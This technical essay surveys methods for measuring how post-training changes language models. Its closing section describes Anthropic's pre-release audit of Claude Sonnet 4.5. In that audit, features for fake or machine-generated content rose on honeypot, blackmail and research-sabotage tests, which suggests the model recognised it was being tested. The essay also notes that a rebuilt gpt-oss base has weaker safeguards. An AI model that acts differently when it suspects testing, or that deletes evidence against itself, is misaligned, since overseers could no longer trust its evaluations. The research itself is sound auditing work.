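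The method depends on the student's starting checkpoint, which is missing for models such as gpt-oss. The tests with known teachers normally used that checkpoint as the reference, and substitutes did not always work. For a Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct student taught by gpt-oss-120b, an older Llama instruct model worked just as well as the true starting point, but the method never found the teacher when either of two Llama base models was the reference. For gpt-oss, Rawat and colleagues used GPT-2 XL, a much older OpenAI model, as the substitute. R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview, an Alibaba reasoning model, ranked highest as possible teachers, but they call any conclusion from this highly uncertain.

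Identifying the teacher with certainty would still leave the student's starting point unknown. DeepSeek distilled R1 into six students that started from six different checkpoints, so knowing that R1 was the teacher isn't enough to establish what any of them was like before. The teacher's score on a probe also doesn't show whether the student's score rose or fell during distillation. A researcher who knows the teacher knows what kind of text the student learned from, but how that text changed the student depends on what the student already represented.

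## Rebuilding an approximate base model from a finished assistant

If an assistant's weights are public but its base checkpoint is not, a researcher can try to make a substitute by training the assistant a little further on ordinary text until it continues documents as a base model would. The researcher then uses the result as the "before" model in the paired comparison.

The rebuilt model starts from the assistant's own weights, so it has the same architecture and tokenizer and probably the same coordinate system. The comparison needs no stitching map or crosscoder, only a subtraction:

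d̃(x) = h_post(x) − h_rebuilt(x)

The estimate d̃(x) equals the true difference d(x) only if h_rebuilt(x) = h_base(x), which nobody can check without the base model. The assistant and the rebuilt model differ only by the extra training, so d̃ is always the effect of that training with its sign reversed. It measures the effect of post-training only to the extent that the extra training undid it.

### gpt-oss-20b-base

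The best-known attempt started from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. In August 2025, less than two weeks after OpenAI released the model, Jack Morris, a PhD student at Cornell Tech and researcher at Meta, published a version he had trained further on web text. According to his Hugging Face model card, *gpt-oss-20b-base* (username jxm), he trained 60,162,048 parameters, 0.3 per cent of the total. VentureBeat's *This researcher turned OpenAI's open weights model gpt-oss-20b into a non-reasoning base* (2025) reports that he thought a small low-rank update might be enough to make the model behave like a base model again if most of what it learned in pretraining was still in its weights.

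A low-rank update adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix:

W′ = W + BA

If W is 2,880 × 2,880, it has about 8.3 million entries. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, they have only 46,080 entries between them. But BA then has a rank of at most 8, so it responds to at most 8 independent directions in the input and writes to at most 8 in the output.

Morris trained 0.3 per cent of the parameters, but this doesn't show that OpenAI's post-training was a small change or that his update reversed it. Suppose post-training changed one matrix by Δ, with singular values of 3, 2 and 1. The best possible rank-1 update removes the largest and leaves the other two, whose squares make up 5/14, or 36 per cent, of Δ's squared Frobenius norm. Post-training that adjusts all the weights can change a matrix in thousands of directions, and no update of much lower rank can restore such a matrix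 exactly. Morris also trained his update to predict web text, not to recover the old weights.

The new model writes like a base model. In one example on the model card, it continues "What is the capital of France?" with a string of other quiz questions. Its safeguards are also weaker than the original's. Morris told critics that he had not recovered the base model's weights, only its "distribution", with some error. Even this is hard to verify because OpenAI hasn't released its base model.

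The rebuilt model retains some of the assistant's behavior. VentureBeat reports that it sometimes acts like a polite chatbot when a prompt labels its speakers "Human" and "Assistant". A true base model might do that too, having read such dialogues on the web. The rebuilt model's ability to carry out reasoning tasks in the original chat template, though less well than before, is stronger evidence. OpenAI presumably taught the model most of this ability in post-training, so the new training seems to have left much of it in place and changed when the model uses it.

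### Why base-like text is weak evidence

Different activations can produce the same text. In the two-entry example used earlier, h_base = (3, 1) and h_post = (3, 2). Suppose the later layers use only the sum of the entries, which is 4 for the base and 5 for the assistant. A rebuilt model with the activation (2, 2) also gives 4, so its output matches the base model's. But the measured difference d̃ is (1, 0), while the true difference d is (0, 1). A researcher would wrongly report that post-training changed the first entry and not the second.

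A model can even produce base-like text without any change to its weights. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) prompted Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with only the start-of-text token, and the assistant generated text resembling pretraining data. If we judged by such samples, the unmodified assistant would qualify as an approximate base, and using it as one would make d̃ zero for every text. However, Morris found that prompting alone didn't work on gpt-oss-20b.

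In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026), Glass, Tucker and colleagues found experimental evidence that training can bring back a behaviour without restoring the weights that used to produce it. They edited the weights of five assistants to suppress one behaviour, then fine-tuned the edited models on general data. Because they had the original weights, they could measure how much of the edit the training undid. After supervised fine-tuning, 69 per cent of the suppressed behaviour had returned on average, but the weights had regained only about 1 per cent of their lost strength along the edited direction.

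Across all 20 runs, which included a second behaviour and reinforcement learning, training undid an average of 0.4 per cent of the edit, and never as much as 2 per cent. The amount of behaviour that returned did not correlate significantly with the amount of the edit undone (r = 0.23, p = 0.32), though 20 runs are too few to exclude a modest correlation. Glass and colleagues infer that the behaviour returned through another mechanism, which they did not trace. Their edit was much simpler than post-training, so the result shows that this can happen to a rebuilt base, but not that it usually does.

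Older work on small models supports the same conclusion. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) fine-tuned a model built to count one letter so that it would count another. With a small learning rate, the model kept attending to the first letter. A larger learning rate could change this only when the old skill was useless for the new task.

What the model learned in pretraining therefore probably survived post-training, and Morris relied on this. For the same reason, what it learned in post-training probably survives a short period of training on web text, in which case h_rebuilt still contains much of what the subtraction is supposed to isolate.

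### Separating the new training's footprint

The extra training may also add something that neither the base nor the assistant had. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) shows that researchers can often tell from the activations what a narrowly fine-tuned model was trained on. The same analysis of ordinary chat tuning, on three pairs of base and chat models from the Qwen and Llama families, found nothing clearly above the baseline. By this method, the changes from the original post-training may therefore be harder to detect than the traces of the extra training. Using broad web text should weaken those traces, but a sample of web pages is still narrower than a typical pretraining corpus.

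Two controls would help to separate the footprint from the effects of post-training. One is to rebuild the base twice, on two different kinds of text. Any part of d̃ that depends on the choice of text can't be an effect of post-training. The part that stays the same could be footprint or an effect of post-training, because both runs might suppress the assistant's behavior in the same way. The other control is to take a model with a public base, train that base on the same text, and record how its activations change. The true base has no post-training to undo, so all of the change is footprint.

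Without such controls, it's hard to learn much about any particular feature from the rebuilt model. For example, Jiralerspong and Bricken used a crosscoder to find a copyright-refusal feature in gpt-oss-20b. One could run gpt-oss-20b-base on the same texts and look for activity along the feature's direction. If the activity persists, the feature may date from pretraining, or post-training may have created it and Morris's update did not remove it. If the activity is gone, the original base may have lacked the feature, or Morris's update may have suppressed it.

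### Recovering the original weights exactly

Under special conditions, researchers can recover the old weights themselves. Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024), in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, assume that several public models come from the same unreleased source and that each differs from it by its own low-rank update. For one weight matrix, model i then has

W′ᵢ = W + Mᵢ, where the rank of Mᵢ is at most r

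The source W is the same in every equation. With only one model, W could be W′₁ minus any low-rank matrix. Subtracting the weights of two models gives M₁ − M₂, but that difference can be split into two low-rank parts in many ways. Each additional model has to fit the same W, which narrows the possibilities.

The method looks for the W and the Mᵢ that minimize Σ‖W′ᵢ − W − Mᵢ‖². It starts with the average of the fine-tuned matrices as its guess for W and then repeats two steps:

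1. Subtract the guess from each W′ᵢ and keep only the r largest singular values of the result. This gives Mᵢ.
2. Subtract each Mᵢ from its W′ᵢ and average the results. This gives the next guess for W.

The method needs no training data and never runs the model. Horwitz and colleagues tested it on models whose source weights they had, so they could check the recovered weights. Five fine-tuned versions were enough for an image classifier and for the image generator Stable Diffusion. The language model Mistral-7B required 12 versions after supervised fine-tuning, or 8 after preference training. The average squared error for Mistral was around 10⁻¹⁶ or smaller. However, they averaged the errors on a logarithmic scale, which gives little weight to the occasional layer that the method recovers badly.

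For the image classifier, the recovered model's last-layer activations closely matched those of the true source. Over 5,000 images, the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) from the source was about 0.000001 for the recovered model, compared with about 0.1 for the fine-tuned versions. This kind of evidence is missing for gpt-oss-20b-base.

Finished chat models rarely meet the conditions. Horwitz and colleagues knew of no family of foundation models whose developer had aligned several versions with low-rank updates, and they call recovery after full fine-tuning "probably [the] hardest case". Recovery also gets harder as the rank of the updates increases. With a fixed number of versions of the image classifier, the error rose steeply when the rank went from 16 to 32.

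gpt-oss-20b may look like a good candidate, since Morris's Hugging Face page lists 125 models that people have fine-tuned from it. But what these models have in common is the finished assistant. At best, the method would return gpt-oss-20b itself, which anyone can already download. Another obstacle is that OpenAI post-trained most of the model's weights in rounded form. Even if OpenAI had several chat versions with low-rank updates, rounding each one would add errors that aren't low-rank.

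### Checking a rebuilt base against a real one

The way to find out whether rebuilding works is to try it where the answer is known. Take an assistant with a public base, such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, rebuild a base from it without using the real one, and then compare the activations of all three models on the same texts. A suitable score is

recovery = 1 − Σ‖h_rebuilt − h_base‖² / Σ‖h_post − h_base‖²

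where both sums run over the same texts. The score is 1 if the rebuilt model matches the true base, 0 if it is no closer to the base than the assistant was, and negative if it is further away. In the two-entry example, the squared distance from the base is 2 for the rebuilt model and 1 for the assistant, so recovery is −1, even though the rebuilt model's text is perfect.

Any comparison of the rebuilt model with the true base has to include the assistant too, because the assistant already resembles its base. A cosine similarity of 0.99 between the rebuilt model and the true base shows no improvement if the assistant scored 0.99 before retraining.

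The choice of texts matters just as much. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B and found similar activations at all depths on web text, but much less similar activations in the later layers on prompts that test instruction following. Training on web text therefore works mostly on inputs where post-training changed the activations least. A rebuilt model could score well on web pages and still behave like an assistant when given an instruction, so the check should report results for the two kinds of text separately.

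Tests of the rebuilt base should also cover particular mechanisms. One candidate is the group of early attention heads that Chen, Ying and colleagues linked to sycophancy in Llama-3.1-8B. The strongest of these heads had more than twice the effect in the assistant as in the base, and a good rebuilt base should bring that effect back down to the base's level. If the rebuilt base writes convincing web text but the heads are still as strong as in the assistant, the retraining has changed the style but not this mechanism.

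Nobody appears to have published such a check. VentureBeat reported that Morris planned to try his approach on instruction-tuned models such as Qwen's, many of which have public bases, but no results seem to have appeared.

The closest evidence comes from research on unlearning, which tries to remove chosen material from a trained model. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) compared a model's activations before unlearning, after unlearning, and after brief retraining on the removed material. They projected the activations onto the two directions along which the original model's activations vary most, then measured how far each altered model had moved from the original, averaged over layers.

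| Yi-6B after 100 removal requests | Accuracy on the removed material: original, unlearned, retrained | Distance from the original: unlearned, retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate 0.000005 | 79%, 9%, 80% | 11.5, 1.4 |
| Learning rate 0.00003 | 79%, 0%, 2% | 133, 105 |

Retraining restored the accuracy and most of the old geometry after the milder unlearning, but neither after the harsher one. This is mildly encouraging for rebuilding, because it shows that retraining can move activations back towards where they were. But the measure covers only two directions out of thousands, so a concept could change completely without affecting it.

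Xu and colleagues could also retrain on exactly the material that the model had lost. Outsiders rebuilding gpt-oss-20b's base must use other text because they don't have OpenAI's pretraining corpus. When Xu and colleagues retrained on unrelated text, in a separate experiment designed to find forgetting that is hard to reverse, accuracy on the removed material rose only from 28 to 32 per cent, and the distance fell only from 26.0 to 24.6.

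## Inferring internal change from a model's outputs

Rebuilding a base model requires the finished model's weights, which the developers of closed models keep private. Outsiders can still send prompts to these models and collect the answers, and sometimes the probabilities of individual tokens. These outputs can show how two models differ in behaviour. It is less clear whether they also show how the models differ internally, but researchers can test this on open-weight models, where they can observe both kinds of difference.

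### Two ways to compare answers

*Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two methods that need only an interface to the models. The researchers sent both models the same 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They then used each method to turn the pairs of answers into hypotheses of the form "model A does X more than model B".

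One method relies on a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to describe the differences:

1. For each prompt, Gemini reads both answers and lists how they differ.
2. A program replaces the names "Model A" and "Model B" with a placeholder, converts each description into a vector and groups similar vectors. The placeholder ensures that "A is wordier" and "B is wordier" end up in the same group.
3. Gemini summarizes each group as one hypothesis.
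4. The program restores the names and assigns the behaviour to the model that most descriptions in the group named. It drops the group if that model accounts for less than 65 per cent of them.

The other method comes from *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025). It passes both models' answers through a third, open-weight model, called the reader, and records which sparse autoencoder features are active on each answer. The reader is Llama 3.3 70B, for which Goodfire has published a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features. For example, if a feature for tables is active in 14 per cent of A's answers and 1 per cent of B's, its difference is 13 percentage points. Gemini relabels the features with the largest differences and summarizes them as hypotheses.

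Jiang and colleagues gave the reader only the answers. Kempf and colleagues also included the prompts, because the meaning of "Yes, you should do it" depends on whether the question was about helping a friend or hurting one.

The second method applies a sparse autoencoder to Llama's activations, not the closed model's. The features therefore describe the text given to Llama, and the same features would be active if a person had typed that text by hand. Jiang and colleagues state that they are interpreting data, so one reader model is enough for text from any model. When a feature for tables is more active on a new release's answers, the new release writes more tables, but it is unknown whether it also represents tables differently.

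The choice of reader also limits what the method can find. Jiang and colleagues found descriptions for 61,521 of the 65,536 features, and suggest that the rest may be missing because Goodfire removed many harmful features. The method may therefore miss differences that only those features would have picked up.

### Scoring a hypothesis

To test the hypotheses, Kempf and colleagues used answers to 500 new prompts. A judge, again Gemini 2.5 Flash, saw a hypothesis and two answers in random order and decided which answer fitted the hypothesis better, or that neither did. The judge didn't know which model the hypothesis named. Let n be the number of pairs, n₊ the number in which the judge picked the model that the hypothesis named, and n₋ the number in which it picked the other one. Then

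frequency = (n₊ + n₋) / n

accuracy = n₊ / (n₊ + n₋)

If the judge picks an answer in 100 of 500 pairs and 90 of these picks match the hypothesis, the frequency is 20 per cent and the accuracy is 90 per cent. If the models don't differ in this behaviour, accuracy should be close to 50 per cent.

Jiang and colleagues had used a single score, which in this notation is roughly (n₊ − n₋)/n, or frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1). This score hides rare but reliable differences. Kempf and colleagues tested a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that other researchers had fine-tuned on risky financial advice. The hypothesis that the model gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice had an accuracy of 100 per cent and a frequency of 3.4 per cent, so it scores 0.034. The hypothesis that it gives shorter answers had an accuracy of 94.2 per cent and a frequency of 82.6 per cent, so it scores 0.73. Sorting by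 this score would therefore put brevity far above harmful advice.

However, the perfect accuracy is based on only 17 pairs (3.4 per cent of 500), and 17 correct picks out of 17 are compatible with a true accuracy of about 80 per cent. Even an accuracy of 80 per cent would still be good evidence of a difference between the models.

### What the methods found and missed

Kempf and colleagues also compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the stable release and a later preview. Using both methods, they found that the preview used more tables and headings, while the stable release wrote more continuous prose. They then checked two of the differences by counting. Tables appeared in 0.7 per cent of the stable version's answers and 13.9 per cent of the preview's, and typeset equations appeared in 5.2 per cent and 11.1 per cent respectively. Google had not documented these changes.

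This is a useful result for a closed model, but it compares two finished releases. The preview might have had different post-training, a different base or both. Google could also have changed the formatting through hidden instructions, without changing any weights. The same applies to a longer comparison by Jiang and colleagues, who studied five OpenAI models from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-5. Each generation gave more answers that weighed trade-offs, and from GPT-4.1 on, models began to offer follow-ups tailored to the request. These are trends across products, and we can't tell from the answers which training stage produced them.

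Hypotheses about Gemini were also less accurate, averaging 63.4 per cent for the description-based method and 72.3 per cent for the reader-based one, whereas both methods averaged more than 87 per cent on the fine-tuned models. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote or reworded the hypotheses and served as judge, so the same blind spots could affect both steps.

Cywiński and colleagues (2025) had fine-tuned Gemma-2-9b-it to assume, without saying so, that the user is a woman. The most instructive result is that neither method found this assumption. Both correctly reported that the fine-tuned model wrote shorter answers and sometimes repeated itself, but these were only side effects of the training.

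Kempf and colleagues confirmed that the assumption of a female user appeared in answers to prompts such as "What should I wear to a wedding?" But only 57 of the 1,000 WildChat prompts seemed well suited to bring it out. They collected 200 answers per model to each of these 57. Fewer than 7 per cent of each model's answers assumed a female user, with no significant difference between the models. A further test with 513 suitable prompts gave the same result. The judge was also unreliable. It classified one answer containing the phrase "especially for women" as assuming a female user and another containing the same phrase as neutral.

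Better prompts might have exposed the assumption, but someone who chooses prompts about clothing already suspects something about gender. Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's internals could plausibly have revealed the assumption, but they did not test this.

### What token probabilities add

Some interfaces return probabilities for the token the model chose and for a few alternatives. These probabilities can show a change that does not appear in the text. For example, two releases may both answer "no" to a question, but the probability of "yes" may be 0.01 in the older release and 0.40 in the newer one.

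Kempf and colleagues used probabilities to look for the places where two models disagree most. They ran the same answer through both models and scored each position by

score = KL / (H₁ + H₂)

KL, also used in on-policy distillation, measures how far the two models' next-token probabilities diverge. H₁ and H₂ are the entropies of the two distributions, which are high when probability is spread over many tokens. Dividing by them favours positions where each model puts most of its probability on a few tokens and those tokens differ between the models. At the highest-scoring positions, the researchers generated 20 continuations with each model.

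The method found mostly formatting differences between the two Gemini versions. At one position, the preview version opened an equation with two dollar signs in all 20 continuations, while the stable version used one. The method pinpoints where two models diverge, but comparing them position by position may be poorly suited to finding differences that extend over a whole answer.

Access to probabilities is also unstable. Dong (2025) announced them for Gemini models on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*. J_Kvt later reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* that the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash did not return them, although 2.5 Flash still did. A user reports in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that requests to preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro had worked until they suddenly began to fail.

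OpenAI's interface has a related restriction. A post titled *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes an error message indicating that probabilities are unavailable for reasoning models. In the thread *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer reports getting them from GPT-5.1 after setting the reasoning effort to "none". These are individual reports, and access can change. If a model returns probabilities only with its reasoning switched off, researchers can use them to study the model only in that setting, which may not be how most people use it.

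### Calibration before and after post-training

In its 2023 GPT-4 technical report, OpenAI plotted the calibration of the pretrained model next to that of the post-trained model. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate, so that about 80 per cent of the answers to which it gives a probability of 0.8 are correct. The pretrained GPT-4 was well calibrated, and the post-trained model was less so. Outsiders could not have made this comparison, and few before-and-after measurements of a closed model have ever been published.

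*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites the report as evidence that post-training can harm calibration even when accuracy improves. For example, a hypothetical model is 80 per cent confident on 100 questions before post-training and gets 80 right. Afterwards, it is 95 per cent confident and gets 82 right, so its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 13 percentage points.

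A very simple internal change could make a model's outputs more confident after post-training. An answer with probability 0.8 has odds of 4 to 1. If post-training doubled all the log-odds, its odds would become 16 to 1 and its probability 0.94. The order of the answers would stay the same, as would everything in the network before the last step. But a thorough rearrangement of how the model represents its own uncertainty could produce the same change in the outputs.

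The comparison also depends on how the model is prompted. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) notes that earlier studies tested instruction-tuned models only in the chat format, so it was unclear how much of the miscalibration came from the format. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* reports that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026) found instruction-tuned models more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's. Some of the apparent miscalibration may therefore come from how the conversation is framed rather than from the model's knowledge.

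Open-weight models let researchers study which stage of post-training changes a model's calibration, but the evidence is not settled. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) presents a theory of how calibration arises from the pretraining loss. It predicts that if a model trained with this loss can predict the distribution of its own answers before it writes the first token, it will be calibrated on text like its training data, even when its answers are grouped by meaning. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss, but preference training and reinforcement learning do not, so the theory gives no reason to expect calibration after those stages.

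However, *BaseCal* (2026) cites findings of overconfidence after instruction tuning and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. These findings can be reconciled with the theory if the test questions differ from the fine-tuning data, because the theory covers only material like that data. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) reports another change. When Llama 2 was given the same questions in different words, the wording accounted for a larger share of the variation in the chat model's answers than in the base model's.

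For current closed models, an outsider could at best draw the "after" half of OpenAI's plot, and only where the interface returns probabilities. Even that half is harder to interpret for models that reason before answering, because the probability of the answer token reflects confidence given the reasoning already written, not given the question alone.

### Answers that do not reflect the representation

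Testing whether changed answers imply a changed representation requires a task with known answers and models whose activations are public. Laubrock asked six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, and their post-trained versions, whether a person or an AI had written each of a set of German texts. The texts were chat messages, newspaper segments and textbook summaries. Both versions of each model received the same plain prompt, without a chat template.

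Laubrock took the answer from the probabilities of the two answer words:

dv = ln P("KI") − ln P("Mensch")

"KI" is German for AI and "Mensch" for human. A higher dv means that the model leans more towards AI. He then measured how well dv separates the two kinds of text with d′ (pronounced "d prime"), a measure of sensitivity from psychology:

d′ = √2 · z(AUC)

Here AUC is the probability that a random AI text has a higher dv than a random human text, and z converts this probability into a position on the normal curve. An AUC of 0.5 gives a d′ of 0, and an AUC of 0.76 gives a d′ of 1. If the model tends to rate human texts as more AI-like than AI texts, d′ is negative. A general bias toward answering "human" doesn't affect d′, because it shifts dv equally for all texts.

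Probes on the activations separated human from AI text well in every model. Their median d′ was 1.35 for the short chats, 2.66 for the newspaper segments and 3.70 for the textbook summaries. The models' answers were often near or below chance. The post-trained version of Qwen3-8B, for example, scored −1.01 on the newspaper segments, so its answers usually ranked a human text as more AI-like than an AI text.

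Post-training lowered the d′ of the answers by an average of 0.34 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.11 to 0.56). For a model that starts slightly above chance, this is roughly a fall in AUC from 0.60 to 0.50. Average d′ fell in all six families, but d′ fell in only 14 of the 18 combinations of model and text type. When two other wordings of the prompt were included, the mean drop was 0.29. Only 8 of the 18 combinations declined with every wording, so the average effect is a poor guide to any particular model.

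The information the probes picked up was superficial, since a classifier that only counted words did as well or better. But the models' activations still distinguished AI text from human text, so it would have been wrong to conclude from the answers alone that post-training had removed this ability.

Even the written answers would not have shown most of this, because in 23 of 36 conditions the model would have given the same answer to more than 95 per cent of the texts. Only the probabilities showed how it ordered them. The probabilities also became more extreme after post-training. Among texts of the same class, dv had a standard deviation of 0.21 to 0.53 in the base models and 0.61 to 2.89 in the post-trained ones. Part of the apparent increase in a model's reaction to a text may therefore come from a stretching of the whole scale, as in the calibration example.

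### A repair in the opposite direction

Laubrock repeated the test with statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", which the models had to call true or false. The highest d′ measurable with these 748 pairs of statements is 4.54.

| Model | Probe, base | Probe, final | Answers, base | Answers, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
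| Gemma 3 4B | 4.54 | 4.34 | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 4.31 | 4.54 | 3.80 |

Probes could read the truth of negated statements from all six base models, but four of the models answered poorly until post-training fixed their answers. Judging by the answers alone, post-training would seem to have taught these models to understand negation. The Gemma figures are less certain because the Gemma base models put less than a third of their probability on the two answer words.

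Laubrock trained a probe on simple statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is in India", and applied it to negated ones. In the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, the probe tended to rank false negated statements above true ones, with a d′ of −1.28 and −1.43. It apparently responded to whether the city was in the country, which suggests that the base models did not account for the word "not". After supervised fine-tuning, new probes of the same kind, trained on the fine-tuned models, scored 0.69 and 3.05.

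The probe results complicate the claim that the representation stayed the same. A probe trained on negated statements classified them perfectly both before and after post-training, so the information was already available. But the direction that separates simple true statements from false ones came to separate negated statements too, so the arrangement of the activations did change. The probes read activations at the last position of the prompt, where the model forms its answer, so the change could be either a new representation of truth or a new step in the readout. The probe scores are consistent with both descriptions.

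### Locating the change

To find where the change took place, Laubrock used model stitching, feeding the output of one checkpoint's lower layers into the upper layers of another without a learned map between them. Laubrock also patched activations between checkpoints at one layer and a chosen set of tokens.

On the textbook summaries, the Apertus base model had a d′ of 0.43 and the fine-tuned model −0.04. A hybrid with the first 8 of its 32 layers from the base model and the rest from the fine-tuned one reached 0.59, while the reverse hybrid fell to −0.50. The early layers were therefore enough to produce the difference in either direction. If post-training had changed only how the model words its answer, the upper layers should have determined the result.

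Both hybrids gave results outside the range of the models they were built from, so stitching itself has effects. Even a single fine-tuned layer under the base model's remaining layers gave 0.73, better than either source model. Stitching shows which weights can transfer a difference between the models, but not that the original model uses those weights to compute it.

In patching experiments at layer 16 of OLMo 2 and Apertus, exchanging the text's activations had almost no effect on authorship judgments. Exchanging the activations of the question and answer cue that followed the text transferred nearly the whole difference. This is consistent with post-training having changed how the model uses its representation of the text, but not the representation itself.

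However, the idea does not hold in every layer. In the lower half of Apertus, giving the base model the fine-tuned model's activations for the text transferred 22 to 46 per cent of the difference. For negated statements in OLMo 2, the share was 82 per cent at layer 12. It was still 75 per cent there when the question came after the statement, so seeing the question first does not explain the result. Fine-tuning had changed how OLMo 2 encodes a negated statement, and the base model's upper layers could use the new encoding correctly.

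In the other three models, the statement's own activations transferred at most 45 per cent (Gemma 3 12B), 23 per cent (Apertus) and 19 per cent (Gemma 3 4B) of the repair. The figure for Gemma 3 4B probably understates the statement's role. When Laubrock put the base model's statement activations into the post-trained Gemma 3 4B, d′ fell from 3.42 to 0.09 at one layer, so the repair depended almost completely on the statement's activations.

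OLMo 2 and Apertus are the most useful pair for judging whether internal change can be inferred from outputs. Supervised fine-tuning greatly improved the answers of both models. Most of the improvement first appeared in the representation of the statement in OLMo 2, whereas in Apertus most of it appeared in the tokens after the statement. Someone with access only to the answers would have missed this difference.

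### New answers from the same representation

Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus 1,994 judgments about whether news texts came from a person or an AI. The judgments were correct in one condition and random in another. He tested the models on his original texts, which were not in the training data.

| Texts | d′ of answers after correct labels | d′ of answers after random labels |
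|---|---|---|
| Newspaper segments | 2.18 | −0.06 |
| Textbook summaries | 1.39 | 0.03 |
| Short chats | −0.58 | −0.21 |

Training with correct labels greatly improved the model's answers on newspaper and textbook texts but made them worse than chance on the chats, because AI-written news and AI-written chat messages differ from human ones in different ways. Before this training, a probe fitted on news already put the chats in the wrong order (d′ = −0.44). After training with correct labels, the model's dv for individual chats correlated at 0.68 with that probe's scores, compared with 0.04 after training with random labels. The model had evidently learned to answer from a signal that the base model already represented, and it applied that signal to chats as well.

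The activations at the text's own tokens hardly changed. A probe trained on the base model worked almost as well on the fine-tuned models, with d′ falling by at most 0.02 except in one case, where it fell by 0.15. Many probes scored near the maximum, where small changes are hard to detect. But probes on the chats scored lower, and there too the information remained while the answers became misleading.

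The random labels had the opposite effect. They barely changed how the answers ordered the newspaper segments, but the d′ of a base-model probe at the last token of the prompt fell by 0.86 in the upper third of the network. After training on ordinary conversations alone, it fell by 0.22. Some of the extra change may come from learning to reply with one of the two answer words, which is visible in the outputs. Still, anyone who judged the model by the d′ of its answers would have missed the extra change.

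OLMo 2 became worse at judging authorship after its official fine-tuning. The experiment doesn't explain why, because training on ordinary conversations alone did not reproduce the decline. Laubrock searched the official training data and found 2,685 requests to judge whether something was true or false but none to judge authorship. This fits the idea that post-training improves the judgments it includes examples of, though other parts of the data could be responsible.

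### What outputs can establish

A model computes its answers from its activations, so if its answers distinguish two kinds of text, its activations must distinguish them too. The reverse does not hold, because the activations can distinguish the two kinds of text even when the answers do not.

In Laubrock's pilot study of closed models, four commercial models judged whether German chat messages were written by a human or an AI and rated their confidence. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 had written the AI messages, but with any of five prompts, GPT-5.4 recognized at most 7 per cent of its own and Opus at most 14 per cent. When Laubrock sorted the messages by Opus's confidence ratings, however, the AUC was between 0.69 and 0.90, depending on the prompt. So Opus had information about who wrote the messages even though it called nearly all of them human.

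GPT-5.4-mini's ratings gave an AUC between 0.20 and 0.34. This is worse than guessing but still informative, since reversing the ratings would give 0.66 to 0.80. Something internal separates the messages in both models, but we can't tell from the ratings whether it represents authorship or only word choice, or whether it dates from pretraining or post-training.

Finding no difference is even weaker evidence. If a behaviour never appears in 500 answers, it could still occur in up to about 0.6 per cent of answers to similar prompts (at 95 per cent confidence). It could also be common on different prompts, as the assumption about the user's gender was.

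Researchers can use outputs to show that post-training caused a behaviour if they also have the training data. Jiang and colleagues used their reader to search a sample of the data for Tulu-3, an open assistant built on Llama-3.1-8B, and found that answers to mathematical prompts often contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". They then gave Tulu-3 new prompts. It used the phrase most for problems with several parts and a named character, even in some programming tasks. Meta's own assistant, made from the same base, never used it. This is good evidence that Tulu-3 picked up the phrase in fine-tuning, and it required no activations from Tulu-3 or its base. Outsiders could find such a phrase in a closed model's answers, but they would have no fine-tuning data to search for its source.

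## Comparisons that developers run on their own unreleased checkpoints

Developers of closed models keep the pretrained model and the post-training snapshots that outsiders try to find substitutes for. They can also read the activations of each checkpoint, and they know the training data. Anthropic and OpenAI have published a few comparisons based on this access. Three are detailed enough to examine closely, but each used a different baseline, and only one of those baselines was a pretrained model.

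### Two snapshots of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), a report on Claude Sonnet 4.5's abilities and safety tests, includes an audit of the model's internals. To the company's knowledge, this was the first such audit of a frontier model before release. The researchers compared the final model with an early snapshot from post-training. They don't specify how early the snapshot was or report a comparison with the pretrained model. The audit can therefore show what changed after the snapshot, but not what changed before it.

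They trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of a post-training snapshot and used this one dictionary for both models. For each feature j, they computed

Δⱼ = mean(fⱼ in the final model) − mean(fⱼ in the early snapshot)

where the means run over all tokens of a dataset. They did this for several datasets and ranked the features by how much they had increased. Four datasets test for misaligned behaviour. One of these consists of synthetic honeypots, which are invented scenarios that give the model a motive and an opportunity to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence against itself. For comparison, the researchers also used random pretraining documents and ordinary chat questions.

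Several features for fake or fictional content were among the ten that increased most on the misalignment tests. Anthropic singled out the first four features in this table. The numbers are ranks, and a dash means the feature was not in the top ten.

| Feature | Honeypots | Blackmail | Research sabotage | Financial crimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake or suspicious content | 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Machine-generated text | 9 | 1 | 8 | – |
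| Rationalism and AI safety | – | 2 | – | 9 |
| Fictional content and entities | – | 7 | – | – |
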